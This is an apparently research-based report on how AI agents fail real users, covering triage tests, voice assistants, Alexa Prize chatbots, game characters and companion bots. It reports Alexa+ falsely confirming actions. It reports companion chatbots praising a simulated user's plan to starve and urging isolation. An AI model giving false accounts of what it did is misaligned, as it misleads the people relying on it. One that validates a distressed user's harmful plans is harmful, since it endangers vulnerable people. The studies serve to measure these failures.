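Tests of newer models on written cases suggest that patients' writing style is not the main problem. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how urgently the patients in 60 cases needed care. The models' answers were acceptable 81.8% of the time with the original exam-style prompts, and 78.7% when the researchers rewrote the cases as patients might put them and let the models answer freely. The rewritten cases kept every fact, whereas many of the messages in Bean's trial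 left some out.

The 60 cases came from the ChatGPT Health test, which reported that the service recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 16 variants of four cases. On their basic versions, the newer models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time when they had to choose a letter in the original format, and 50% when they answered freely. Every free answer marked as an error told the patient to get care the same day, which counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many answers also asked the patient to check something and go sooner if it was bad, but a one-message test has no follow-up.

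Evidence from newer models with real people is thin. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors supervised all the conversations and found no reason to stop any under the safety rules agreed beforehand, but they corrected the chatbot or added something in up to six. The study was at a single hospital, had no comparison group, and was paid for by Google's parent company. It also tested only half of the exchange, because patients giving a history don't have to choose among the model's suggestions.

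*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is the closest thing to a repeat of Bean's trial. It enrolled 6,360 people. Each participant read one of 48 cases and made a first guess, then used either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models and answered again. Comparing the two answers should show how much each tool improves on people's first guesses. The trial register lists the study as completed but gives no results.

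## Why do phone and home assistants still fail at reminders, calls and messages?

In 2025 and 2026, the best-known voice assistants moved from fixed lists of intents to language models. Amazon rebuilt Alexa as Alexa+, Google replaced Google Assistant with Gemini on phones, and Apple (2026) announced a new version of Siri called Siri AI. People can now say much more in their own words, but many users complain that the new versions are worse at short, routine requests.

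### How people learned to speak in keywords

When Alexa was new, developers had to list the exact phrases that would trigger each function, and users had to remember them. To use an add-on, for example, users had to say "Alexa, ask", followed by the add-on's name and the command. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, calls this "a familiar but unnatural pattern".

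Siri had no such formula, but people learned a similar lesson from using it. Pixel Envy points out that users could discover its limits only by trying something and failing. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) writes that Siri's shortcomings "trained" him to use it for little more than reminders, timers, music and messages sent while driving.

These are recollections, not measurements, but they may help explain the complaints. Long-standing users had mostly given up on requests that failed and kept the phrases that worked. The old assistants therefore did better on the requests these users made than they would have on the full range of requests they might have made. A new assistant could be better overall and still be worse on the few phrases its users rely on.

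### One phone call, step by step

A phone assistant can fail at any step of handling a request. When someone says "Call Anna", it has to hear the request, work out what it means, find Anna's number, choose the right tool and tell the user what it is doing.

To hear a request, the right device has to wake up and turn the speech into text. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, describes requests that got no reply and an iPhone that answered when she was talking to her watch. If the recogniser mishears a name as "Hannah", the assistant may call the wrong person even if every later step works. Apple reports that human judges preferred its new dictation system 44.7% of the time and the old one 17.6% of the time. The judges considered things like punctuation and layout as well as meaning, so the result doesn't show how often the system gets a contact's name right.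 The new dictation also needs a recent, high-end device.

"Call Anna" is easy to interpret, but "call her back" depends on what came before. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) notes that older assistants typically treated each utterance as a separate request, whereas language models can use the earlier conversation. Interpretation is probably the step that has improved most. *The New Siri AI*, based on a trial of a beta version, reports that dictation still felt a bit behind but that the language model understood most requests.

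**Contact lookup.** A language model doesn't have Anna's contact details, so other software has to find them. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on an experimental assistant that sends email in three steps. The model calls one function to turn a name into a contact's ID number, another to turn the ID into an address, and a third to send the message. The lookup function returns one ID or nothing. If there are two Annas in the address book, the model may receive one ID with no sign that there is another. If Anna's entry is under a nickname, the function may return nothing, and the assistant may tell the user that she isn't in their contacts.

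**Tool choice.** The assistant also has to pick the function that makes phone calls and fill in its details. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by two of the people who rebuilt Alexa, explains how Alexa+ does this. The model first chooses an "expert", a component that handles one kind of task, then one of that expert's functions, and then the values the function needs. A request that begins "let me know when" could belong to the notification, reminder or calendar expert. Luu Tran, one of the engineers, thinks that choosing the expert is probably the hardest step and that a mistake there is very hard to recover from later.

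Tran's team first tried to improve accuracy by adding an example to the model's instructions whenever they found a bug. This eventually made accuracy worse, because the instructions became too long and some examples contradicted others. Background information could also reduce accuracy. A list of the lights in the house helps with "turn on the lights", but it made the model less accurate when someone asked for music.

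Finally, the assistant has to confirm to the user what it has done. A reviewer for Fortune (2025) asked Alexa+ for music, and it replied that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. Amazon suggested changing a setting, so the fault may have been in the connection to Spotify, but the reply was still false. A false confirmation does less harm with a phone call than with a reminder, because the user can hear that the call isn't ringing.

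Small error rates add up over these steps. If each of the five works 98% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, only about 90% of calls will go through correctly. Someone who makes three calls a day would then have about two fail each week.

### From Google Assistant to Gemini

Google told users on its help page that Gemini would "understand the same commands as Google Assistant" while also letting them speak naturally. In August 2026 it began emailing people that Assistant was going away. It started removing Assistant from phones, tablets and watches on September 4, and warned that users would not be able to switch back. Assistant was to remain on Google TV and, to some extent, on Google Home, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Assistant dies in September*.

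By the end of the month, many phones no longer had the option to return to Assistant (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*; Simons, 2026, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*).

The complaints soon followed. Sharma (2026), in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*, collected them from a Reddit thread in October:

- **Calls:** one user said that Gemini usually failed to make a call, claimed that a contact didn't exist, or rang a nearby business with a similar-sounding name.
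- **Timers and alarms:** some people had to ask several times. One had given up and now asks a partner with an iPhone to set the kitchen timer.
- **Navigation:** Gemini often didn't recognise a contact's name when a driver asked for directions to that person's house. Others said that requests in the car froze for a minute or two and then cancelled themselves.
- **Music:** Gemini wouldn't play YouTube Music for one person, and suggested going back to Google Assistant.

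Another user complained that functions that used to work now led to "a detailed conversation about how it can't perform that function". It is better for an assistant to admit that it can't do something than to pretend it can, but the user has still lost a function that the old assistant had.

Gemini may have called the wrong business because it misheard the name, failed to find the contact, or searched a map instead of the address book. The user sees the same result in each case, so it is hard to identify the cause from a complaint like this.

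Sharma's article included a reader poll, which had received more than 1,300 votes when Walker (2026), in *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders*, reported the results:

| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| A downgrade; I want Google Assistant back | 42% |
| A mixed bag | 20.9% |
| Fine for AI tasks but struggles with basic commands | 16.3% |
| An improvement | 13% |
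| Haven't used Gemini as an assistant | 7.8% |

About 14% of the voters who had used Gemini called it an improvement. But the voters chose to take part, and many probably came across the poll while reading an article about how bad Gemini was. People whose timers work have little reason to read such an article or post on Reddit. One of Walker's readers wrote that Gemini was "working just fine" on lots of phones.

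The posts and the poll are good evidence that some people have these problems and that a good number are unhappy. They don't show how often Gemini fails, which could be one call in five or one in five hundred. Walker's headline goes well beyond what the poll supports.

### Siri AI and Alexa+

Apple and Amazon made the same kind of change but left users a way back:

| | Gemini on phones | Siri AI | Alexa+ |
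|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the public | Replaced Assistant in September 2026 | Beta from September 2026 | Gradually from March 2025 |
| Can users go back? | No | Yes, to "Siri Classic" | Yes |
| Language models | Google's Gemini | Apple's, built with Google | Several, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude |

In March 2025, Apple said that a Siri able to act within and across apps would take longer than it had thought, in a statement reproduced in TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025). In Siri AI, the version Apple eventually released, a component called the system orchestrator connects the language models to an index of the user's own information, such as messages and emails, and to the App Toolbox, which helps it use the functions of apps.

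The index covers an outside app only if its developer has connected it to Apple's search system, Spotlight, as MacRumors explains. If Anna sent her new number through an app that isn't connected, Siri AI can't find it there, even if it interprets the question correctly. Building the connection can also be awkward. At an Apple developer session, someone with a contacts app asked whether a "close but imperfect match" to Apple's format for a person would be enough for the new Siri.

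Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, thinks that Siri AI's models are well behind its competitors', but that its access to the phone's own apps gives it an advantage no rival can match. Gemini, by contrast, has a strong model but, if its critics are right, has trouble placing a call.

Users also complain that Siri AI fails at simple tasks. Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, quotes a shopper who asked Siri what was left on a grocery list and got home to find that it had read out only part of the list. The same thing happened each time the shopper tried again. Someone who only hears the list while shopping can't easily tell that items are missing.

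Amazon has been more open about why routine requests are hard for language models. When it launched Alexa+, it acknowledged that these models often give different answers to the same question, which may be acceptable in a chat but not when controlling devices in someone's home. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, Tran says that playing the right music on the right speaker "most of the time" isn't acceptable.

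A voice assistant has only a second or two to respond, which limits how much it can reason about a request, because generating text is the slowest part of the process. Amazon's engineers found that having the model reason in words before acting could improve accuracy, but they turned this off in the live system because it took too long. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, reasoning also made a model less sensitive to how a question was worded, so an assistant that skips reasoning to respond faster may be more sensitive to wording.

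They also let a small, fast model start on a request while a larger one checks its choice. If the larger model chooses differently, the system discards the small model's work. Tran warns that this is safe only for actions that do no harm or can be undone, which would include looking up Anna's number but not calling her.

Neither company's account includes a success rate for calls, reminders or messages. Apple reports that people preferred its new server model's answers on 64.7% of prompts and the old model's on 8.7%, but those tests covered text in general, so they don't show whether the new model is more likely to call the right contact.

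### Is the problem understanding, or everything else?

Many of the complaints seem to have little to do with language. In December 2025, Android Authority (2025) described a video in which Adam Hrivnacky gave commands to Gemini on his phone and on a Google home display. The phone handled them, but the display failed at several. Since Gemini could understand the commands on the phone, the trouble with the display was probably in how Google had connected Gemini to it, though the software on the two devices may differ in other ways.

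Some functions are missing. According to an Android Authority review, Gemini on a watch needs a connection to the phone even to set a timer or create a reminder. Siri AI launched only in English. Apple may also have intended some of what users call failures. Stinson mentions users annoyed that Siri wouldn't read out messages while the phone was locked, but a phone that did so would read them to anyone who picked it up.

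Slow replies were a problem from the start. SlashGear's *Google's Gemini Proves AI Isn't Ready To Replace Your Smart Assistant* found that an early version of Gemini took 10 seconds to give the height of the Empire State Building, while Google Assistant answered within one second. That version has long since been replaced, but the requests that freeze in people's cars suggest that delays still happen.

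Broken connections to other devices also cause failures. *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) describes an Alexa+ user whose assistant could not find any of their ten smart plugs. Tangermann reports that Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who tested Alexa+ for The Verge, blamed "underpowered hardware" and what felt like a "surface-level integration" with her smart home.

Other cases are harder to classify. In one of Trock's examples, Alexa+ responded to "turn off this light in 10 minutes" by creating a one-time routine and confirming it repeatedly without ever scheduling it. It had evidently identified the light and the time, but it used a complicated tool for a simple job. An older assistant with one fixed route for that request would have had less opportunity to make that mistake. Another user asked for the local post office and got the address of a law firm in the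 next town, which could be a bad search or a bad guess by the model.

Some Siri AI users report that it has difficulty with accents. This is the clearest failure to understand, but it comes from the speech recogniser rather than the language model.

### What the new assistants can do that the old ones couldn't

The old assistants had plenty of failures too. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a host who tells Siri "Party begins and let all the guests in!" and gets a page of web results. They weren't always reliable at simple things either. The reviewer for Consumer Reports found the old Alexa so buggy that he began moving his smart home away from it a couple of years before he tried Alexa+, which he thought was much better at understanding people.

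Nobody appears to have published a fair comparison of the old and new versions of an assistant, which would give both the same spoken requests several times each and count the failures. The closest substitutes are a few informal tests by individual writers, mostly of Siri and mostly favourable.

Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeated a set of requests that its author had tried on Siri eight years earlier. The old version had always failed on "I'd like a romantic place for Italian food near my office" because of the words "near my office". The new version handled it flawlessly.

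A Techlicious reviewer spent two weeks comparing the old and new Siri on everyday tasks. He asked the new Siri to turn on his 7:30 alarm, asked which other alarms he had around that time, and then told it to turn those on too. It correctly turned on the 7:33 and 7:36 alarms. He called the new Siri "a clear step up", although some features Apple had advertised still didn't work.

Persaud had trouble getting Siri to answer at all, but was impressed when it did. With a holiday booking open on her screen, she asked about transport from the airport. Siri found a friend's group chat message saying the transfer was free, then opened a new message so she could check that somebody had booked it.

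Google's list of advertised examples includes a request that changes halfway through, in which the user asks for the living room lights to be set for a film and then adds "Oh but not the reading lamp". The same list includes "Call Mom", a request that one of Walker's readers said Gemini couldn't carry out.

Alexa+ can handle some requests that depend on a future event. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, asked it to let him know if his dog hadn't been fed by noon on any day. The assistant has to watch a camera feed, recognise the dog, and send a message only if it hasn't been fed by then. This is close to the reminder to call Mum "as soon as she's off the phone to my sister". But it works only because a camera points at the dog's bowl. The account also comes from the company selling the product.

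People who found the old keywords hardest to learn may have the most to gain from the new assistants. *Interacting with Alexa* suggests that assistants that remember the conversation could help adults with Down syndrome, who would not have to keep repeating the wake word and could ask follow-up questions as they thought of them. There is still very little evidence on whether the new assistants help them.

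## What goes wrong when people talk to an agent for entertainment?

Many different replies would do when someone tells a chatbot about their cat, whereas an assistant asked to call Anna has only one right number to call. Counting correct answers is therefore not enough to measure robustness in entertainment applications, so researchers look at how long people keep talking, how they rate the conversation afterwards, how often they complain, and whether the replies make sense to someone reading the transcript.

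Users also choose the topic and may drop it because they are bored. Some say strange or rude things to see what will happen. A player may think the funniest thing to say to an agent is that it is a character in a video game, while a person booking a hotel has little reason to say that to the booking agent.

### Chirpy Cardinal's conversations with Alexa customers

See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied conversations between people and Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. From December 2019 to June 2020, Alexa customers in the US could say "let's chat", and Amazon would connect them to a competing bot at random. They chatted by choice and could stop at any time.

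*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) reports that half of Chirpy's conversations ended within 2 minutes 16 seconds, while the longest tenth lasted about 13 minutes or more. Users rated Chirpy 3.6 out of 5 on average, within 0.1 of the highest-ranked bots.

See and Manning studied the component of Chirpy that chatted about everyday life, such as food, family and plans. It opened with a question written by the team, and a small GPT-2 language model generated its later replies. On each turn, the model produced 20 possible replies, and the software discarded repetitive ones and usually chose the longest that contained a question. The team kept these chats to fewer than three bot messages on average, because in longer ones a bad reply would often derail the conversation.

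The researchers collected 393,841 exchanges, each made up of the conversation so far, the bot's reply and the user's next message. One of them then looked for errors in a random sample of 100, without seeing how the user had responded. In 22 of the 100, the user's words were unclear because of speech recognition errors, background noise, slips of the tongue or ambiguity. In 12, the user had already expressed dissatisfaction. Setting these cases aside left 69 exchanges in which Chirpy had a fair chance of replying well:

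| Error in Chirpy's reply | All 100 exchanges | 69 exchanges without these problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored what the user said | 20% | 14.5% |
| Referred to something nobody had mentioned | 17% | 10.1% |
| Made a strange or false assumption | 15% | 17.4% |
| Asked for information the user had already given | 12% | 15.9% |
| Made no clear sense | 12% | 7.2% |
| Repeated itself | 6% | 4.3% |
| Insulted someone | 1% | 1.4% |
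| Any of these | 53% | 46.4% |

Users' unclear speech and earlier dissatisfaction made errors more likely. In the 31 exchanges with at least one of these problems, about 68% of replies contained an error. When Chirpy couldn't tell what the user meant, it tended to reply as if the user had said something more predictable, or to ask a vague question such as "What is it?"

But nearly half of the replies to clear, contented users also contained an error. In the researchers' example, a user says their cat threw up on the couch, and the bot asks whether they got a new cat. The user's message is clear, but the bot's reply, though on topic, makes no sense.

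These error rates are out of date. The team used a small model because larger ones were too slow and expensive, and See and Manning expected a much larger model to make very different errors. The finding about unclear speech may be less dated, since people still talk to devices in noisy kitchens, although speech recognition has improved.

Users' language also depends on the bot they are talking to. Chirpy used a classifier to identify the type of each message, such as an opinion, a question or a complaint. Paranjape and colleagues trained it on conversations with Gunrock, the bot that had won the previous competition. It scored 0.78 out of 1 on messages from Gunrock's users but only 0.53 on messages from Chirpy's.

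Adding tens of thousands of Chirpy messages that the classifier had labelled itself raised the score by only 0.01. Adding 2,407 messages labelled by people raised it to 0.81. Even real conversations with one bot may therefore be poor training data for another.

### Most errors drew no complaint

Of the 53 replies with errors, only 8 (15%) drew an immediate complaint. The researchers defined complaints broadly, to include asking what the bot meant, saying it had misheard, criticising it, objecting to a personal question, being offensive, and trying to change the subject or stop. They estimated automatically that about 12% of all user messages met this definition, so users complained only slightly more often after errors than they did overall.

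Larger samples of each type of complaint showed that errors made most types more likely. Still, anyone monitoring only complaints would have missed most of the errors.

Chirpy's users, unlike people misled by pretending, could often see that a reply was wrong, and they let it pass. Some tried to help, including one who explained that to clean a room "you pick things up and put them away".

Users were least tolerant of repetition, which made six of the eight types of complaint more likely. Complaints the bot did not deal with also led to more trouble. Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to criticise the bot or leave after an error, and more likely to be offensive even after a good reply.

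Some complaints were about privacy rather than errors. When Chirpy asked "What are you up to today?", a normal question between strangers in the US, some users asked whether it was spying on them. Others shared their feelings freely. Questions about emotions and living situations drew the most privacy complaints, and people were more comfortable discussing their pets than their partners. Users differ in which questions they find friendly or intrusive, so no single set of questions will suit everyone.

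### Using complaints to choose better replies

See and Manning used the complaints to train a model that could choose between possible replies:

1. A researcher read 3,240 user messages and marked the ones that expressed dissatisfaction.
2. A program gave every other user message a score. Hand-written patterns caught the obvious complaints. For the rest, the program found the seven most similar marked messages and calculated what share of them expressed dissatisfaction.
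3. A language model learned to predict this score from the conversation so far and the bot's reply, without seeing the user's response.
4. When Chirpy's generator produced 20 possible replies, the trained model picked the one it considered least likely to draw a complaint.

The main advantage is that users supply the training labels as they talk, so nobody has to judge hundreds of thousands of bot replies by hand.

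In 270 conversations, a member of the team tested the method by comparing the chosen reply with a random one from the other 19, without knowing which was which. The evaluator preferred the chosen reply in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest.

This is a modest improvement, and the test was fairly easy. The researchers had removed the conversations in which the user was unclear or already dissatisfied, so the test doesn't show that the method helps with the messages that gave Chirpy the most trouble. They also compared the method with picking a reply at random, whereas Chirpy normally picked the longest suitable one. They hadn't yet built the method into the live bot.

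The trained model's predictions also had almost no correlation with whether a reply contained an error (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The model relied more on whether the user had complained earlier and on which question Chirpy asked. For example, "Did you have fun?" drew fewer complaints than "What happened?" But Chirpy often repeated questions like "What happened?" after an unclear or negative answer, so the conversation may already have been going badly. A model trained this way could learn to ask pleasant questions whether or not they fit.

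### Rude messages

More than 10% of conversations with Chirpy contained profanity or openly offensive language, according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab. Some of the users in these conversations were probably just curious about what the bot would say.

The team tried several kinds of reply and counted how often the user was offensive again. Declining politely and changing the subject worked best, as in "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" Replies that changed the subject reduced repeat offences by as much as 53% compared with replies that didn't. Adding the user's name reduced them by about another 6%. Asking users why they had made the offensive remark slightly increased repeat offences, and scolding them made no significant difference.

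Most voice assistants have a female voice by default, so the researchers worried that their own advice to politely sidestep abuse might reinforce bad expectations about how women should respond to it.

### SlugBot's users preferred stories and games

Chirpy asked a question on almost every turn to keep conversations going, and some users told it that it asked too many. An earlier bot had the same problem. Bowden, Juraska and colleagues (2019), in *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling*, studied SlugBot, a semi-finalist in the 2018 Alexa Prize, using more than 10,000 conversations from a single month. SlugBot mostly retrieved material that people had written in advance. It could tell stories, play word games, chat about 42 topics such as dinosaurs and *Star Wars*, and search for facts. Here are the average ratings of conversations that included each activity, and the average time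 people spent on it:

| Activity | Rating out of 5 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 3.62 | 106 seconds |
| Games | 3.20 | 104 seconds |
| General chat | 3.12 | 102 seconds |
| Search | 3.01 | 45 seconds |

The ratings don't prove that stories made people happier. Users rated the whole conversation, and they partly chose their own activities. Longer conversations also had higher ratings, so people who stayed long enough to hear a story may already have been enjoying themselves.

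A follow-up study supports the same ranking, though. Bowden and colleagues had 16 people use SlugBot for 20 to 30 minutes and then describe the experience. They generally liked the stories and games, including the bot's accounts of its own dreams, but almost all agreed that it was too controlling in general chat. One wrote that "the system had more control of the conversation than I did".

In one conversation from the study, SlugBot said it could talk about things the user was interested in. The user asked when the cellist Pablo Casals was born, and it answered correctly. The user then asked about his most famous cello work, but the speech recogniser transcribed "Pablo Casals" as "public songs". SlugBot said it loved all kinds of music and asked what the user liked. The user said classical cello and named Casals again. SlugBot said it wished it knew more, offered some music trivia, and said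 that Rihanna had been in the film *Battleship*.

SlugBot took control of the conversation because it had run out of things to say. A question or a piece of trivia kept it going, but only by ignoring the user's interests. The same behaviour annoyed people less in a game. If SlugBot asks whether you would rather face a T. rex or a brontosaurus, you know what kind of answer to give, and you don't expect to set the topic. In general chat, people had to guess what SlugBot could discuss, much as Moore's habitability gap would predict. Some began to use shorter, simpler sentences and to avoid topics it might not be able to handle.

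A current language model could talk about Casals at length, so a shortage of material is largely no longer a problem. But users can still want more control over where the conversation goes.

### Game characters that answer free speech

Video games traditionally let players choose from a few lines of dialogue. Some now include characters that answer whatever a player types or says.

The best-known case began on May 16, 2025, when Epic Games added Darth Vader to *Fortnite*. Players could speak to him, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated replies in the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones. The Walt Disney Company, which owns *Star Wars*, said it had worked closely with Jones's family.

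Vader swore at a player that same day, as Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports. In another clip, he appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic changed the character within hours and said neither reply should happen again. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes more offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people.

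Epic had anticipated trouble and given the model instructions and filters against replies that broke Epic's rules. It had also turned the feature off by default for children, and Vader would leave a player's team if the player kept trying to make him break the rules. But Epic couldn't list every remark that millions of players might make, and it fixed particular replies after somebody had posted them online.

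The clips don't show how often this happened. In one harmless clip, a player discussed a car with Vader, who stayed in character and said that the Force was "a far more potent ally than any Jeep Wrangler". Epic probably hadn't planned for that conversation, and Vader handled it rather well.

In November 2025, the Chinese martial arts game *Where Winds Meet* gave many of its minor characters the same freedom, and players soon tested them. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* describes a player who persuaded a character called Zhao Dali that he was going to be a father, then demanded child support. Another asked Zhao what to cook with potatoes and ketchup. He suggested frying the potatoes, but pointed out that the Song dynasty, when the game is set, had no ketchup.

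Many players enjoyed that the game's characters accepted any false claim they made, which would be a serious fault in a booking agent. PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* quotes one player who tried to turn a cook into a vegan, wrote an advertising strategy for a woodcutter, and called the conversations "the most fun I had in the game". Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (2025) also praises the characters.

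A review in The World of Chinese complained that players could too easily spoil the illusion of the game's world. A character that delights players looking for a joke may disappoint those who want to believe in that world.

The developers limited the damage by keeping these characters away from the main plot. According to GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?*, the chatbot characters don't replace the major characters or change the game's history, although players can talk some of them into completing quests. An absurd belief of Zhao's therefore has little effect on the rest of the game.

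A character that has to act on what players say has less room for error than one that only talks. AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) describes PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that talks with players and fights beside them in real time. If a player shouts for help and the teammate runs the wrong way, it has clearly responded incorrectly.

### Does free conversation make a game more enjoyable?

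*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 130 players, using two versions of a short game about a new student organising a campus festival. In one version, players chose from preset lines and the characters gave scripted replies. In the other, players wrote whatever they liked and GPT-4.1-mini generated the replies.

Players with the free-form version felt more in control of their actions but found the game more mentally demanding, partly because they had to work out how to phrase things and partly because they couldn't predict how the characters would respond. They also trusted the system less and found it less usable. Their overall enjoyment did not differ significantly.

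The extra effort was greatest in the most open-ended parts of the game, such as making friends with a character. There the model scored each message, typically from -5 to +15, and the player had to raise the character's liking for them from 20 to 100. A player choosing from preset lines can pick the friendliest one, but a player typing free text has to think of something charming to say at least six times.

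The experiment doesn't show whether the trouble came from writing freely or from the generated replies, because the two versions differed in both. The questionnaire on overall enjoyment was only borderline reliable, so it could have missed a small benefit. A campus festival built by researchers may also be less fun to disrupt than a large commercial game. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that more freedom automatically means more enjoyment.

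*Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) reports that players in earlier studies found characters played by dialogue agents surprising and engaging, but quickly noticed when the characters contradicted themselves. It adds that researchers know little about when players forgive these mistakes.

A villain who is supposed to frighten the player poses a harder problem, because "please stop" may be a line in the scene or a real request to stop. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models playing a hostile game character. The models were instructed to stay menacing and in character, but also to respect signals about the player's safety. A language model played the users, with a variety of realistic behaviour.

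The models failed in opposite ways. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B continued the scene despite the player's safety signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character. Breaking character is clearly the better mistake when the player is actually upset, but it ruins the game for a player who is enjoying the scene.

### What people want from role-play services

Fiction and real life are even harder to tell apart on services where the conversation is the whole product. Character.AI lets people create characters and share them, while Replika gives each user a single companion. Many users are young. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 72% of US teenagers had interacted with an AI companion, and notes that Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it intended to ban under-18s.

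To learn what people use Character.AI for, Kieserman and colleagues collected descriptions of 5.8 million characters, analysed 2,468 of them closely, and read 2,078 Reddit posts by users. Much of what they found looked more like interactive fiction than companionship. Many people wanted romantic stories, often with a powerful or dangerous man, and others wanted to explore a fantasy world. But the descriptions show what the characters' creators hoped for, not what happened in the conversations.

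Some users complained that characters made a story sexual or violent when they didn't want it, while others complained that the characters held back too much. A stricter filter would please the first group but make the second group's problem worse. The same person may also want different things in different stories, so the agent has to infer what they want from what they write.

Feelings from a story can also carry over into life. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) calls this "bleed", a term from live role-playing. It discusses the journalist Kevin Roose, who played along with a chatbot's dramatic talk about AI turning on humanity and came away deeply unsettled. Novels, films and games have familiar ways of showing where the fiction begins and ends, but chatbots don't yet have any.

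### When a user is in real distress

Some people bring serious problems to these products. The BBC has reported on a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide. His mother says a Character.AI chatbot encouraged him. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a language model play nine users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or violent resentment of women. A clinical psychologist reviewed the profiles. In 1,674 exchanges with these simulated users, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. When the researchers repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of its replies were harmful.

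The harmful replies were mostly kind in tone. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed what the user had said, which is pleasant when the user is describing a hobby. But when the user said they intended to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. When a simulated user with an eating disorder said they planned to go without food, Replika praised them for taking responsibility and promised its support "no matter what". It told another simulated user, who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

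Replika did worse with some indirect signs of trouble than with explicit ones. In the scenario about withdrawing from others, 47% of its replies were harmful, compared with none when the user spoke openly of suicide. Each figure is based on only about 30 replies.

The overall rates are also uncertain because another language model, GPT-5, decided which replies were harmful. It agreed with people on 86.8% of a sample of 250, but if 15% of the sample was harmful, calling every reply harmless would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out harmful replies.

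Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared companion products with general-purpose chatbots. They ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, in which the user was having suicidal thoughts or had begun to make a plan. GPT-5.4 then looked for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief, discouraging contact with other people, or helping with the plan. This is the share of conversations with at least five instances:

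| System | Five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still did about as badly as the companion products, so failing to notice the danger was only part of the problem. The companion products often listened without judgement but rarely directed the user to help.

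In this study, Replika responded worse to explicit language. It averaged 6 harmful instances per conversation when the user had suicidal thoughts and 18 when the user had a plan, while GPT-5.5's average fell from 3.0 to 1.3. The Replika result seems to conflict with Juneja and Lomidze's, but Juneja and Lomidze judged each reply as harmful or harmless, while Liao and colleagues could count several behaviours in one reply. Replika may also have changed between the two studies.

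The differences in the table are too large to dismiss, but the exact numbers depend on the judge, GPT-5.4. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but their review doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", which the researchers then revised. This behaviour increased most in companion products when users had a plan. OpenAI makes both the judge and GPT-5.5.

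Language may also have contributed. The simulated users reflected Singapore's mix of languages, including Singlish, its colloquial English. The researchers warn that models trained mainly for American or European users may respond differently to such language.

The general-purpose chatbots also had an advantage because they weren't playing a friend or lover. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten language models as companions. The risks grew as conversations went on, and even models with good overall safety could do harm through the relationship itself. A low score for GPT-5.5 or Claude in Liao and colleagues' table therefore doesn't guarantee that a companion built on the same model would be as safe.

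## Which design methods help?

No single design method deals with every failure described so far. Telling people what an agent does may prevent some unsupported requests, but it won't help the agent follow a request that changes halfway through. The methods also differ in what they cost and in whether anyone has tried them on real people:

| Method | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Real users in the test? |
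|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the scope | Unsupported requests | Little, but hard for a general-purpose agent | No test, only designers' advice |
| Suggested replies | Wording the agent doesn't understand | Users see only the options on offer | Yes |
| Asking before acting | Ambiguous and incomplete requests | The user's time and patience | Rarely |
| Restating the request | Requests that arrive in pieces | An extra model call on each turn | No |
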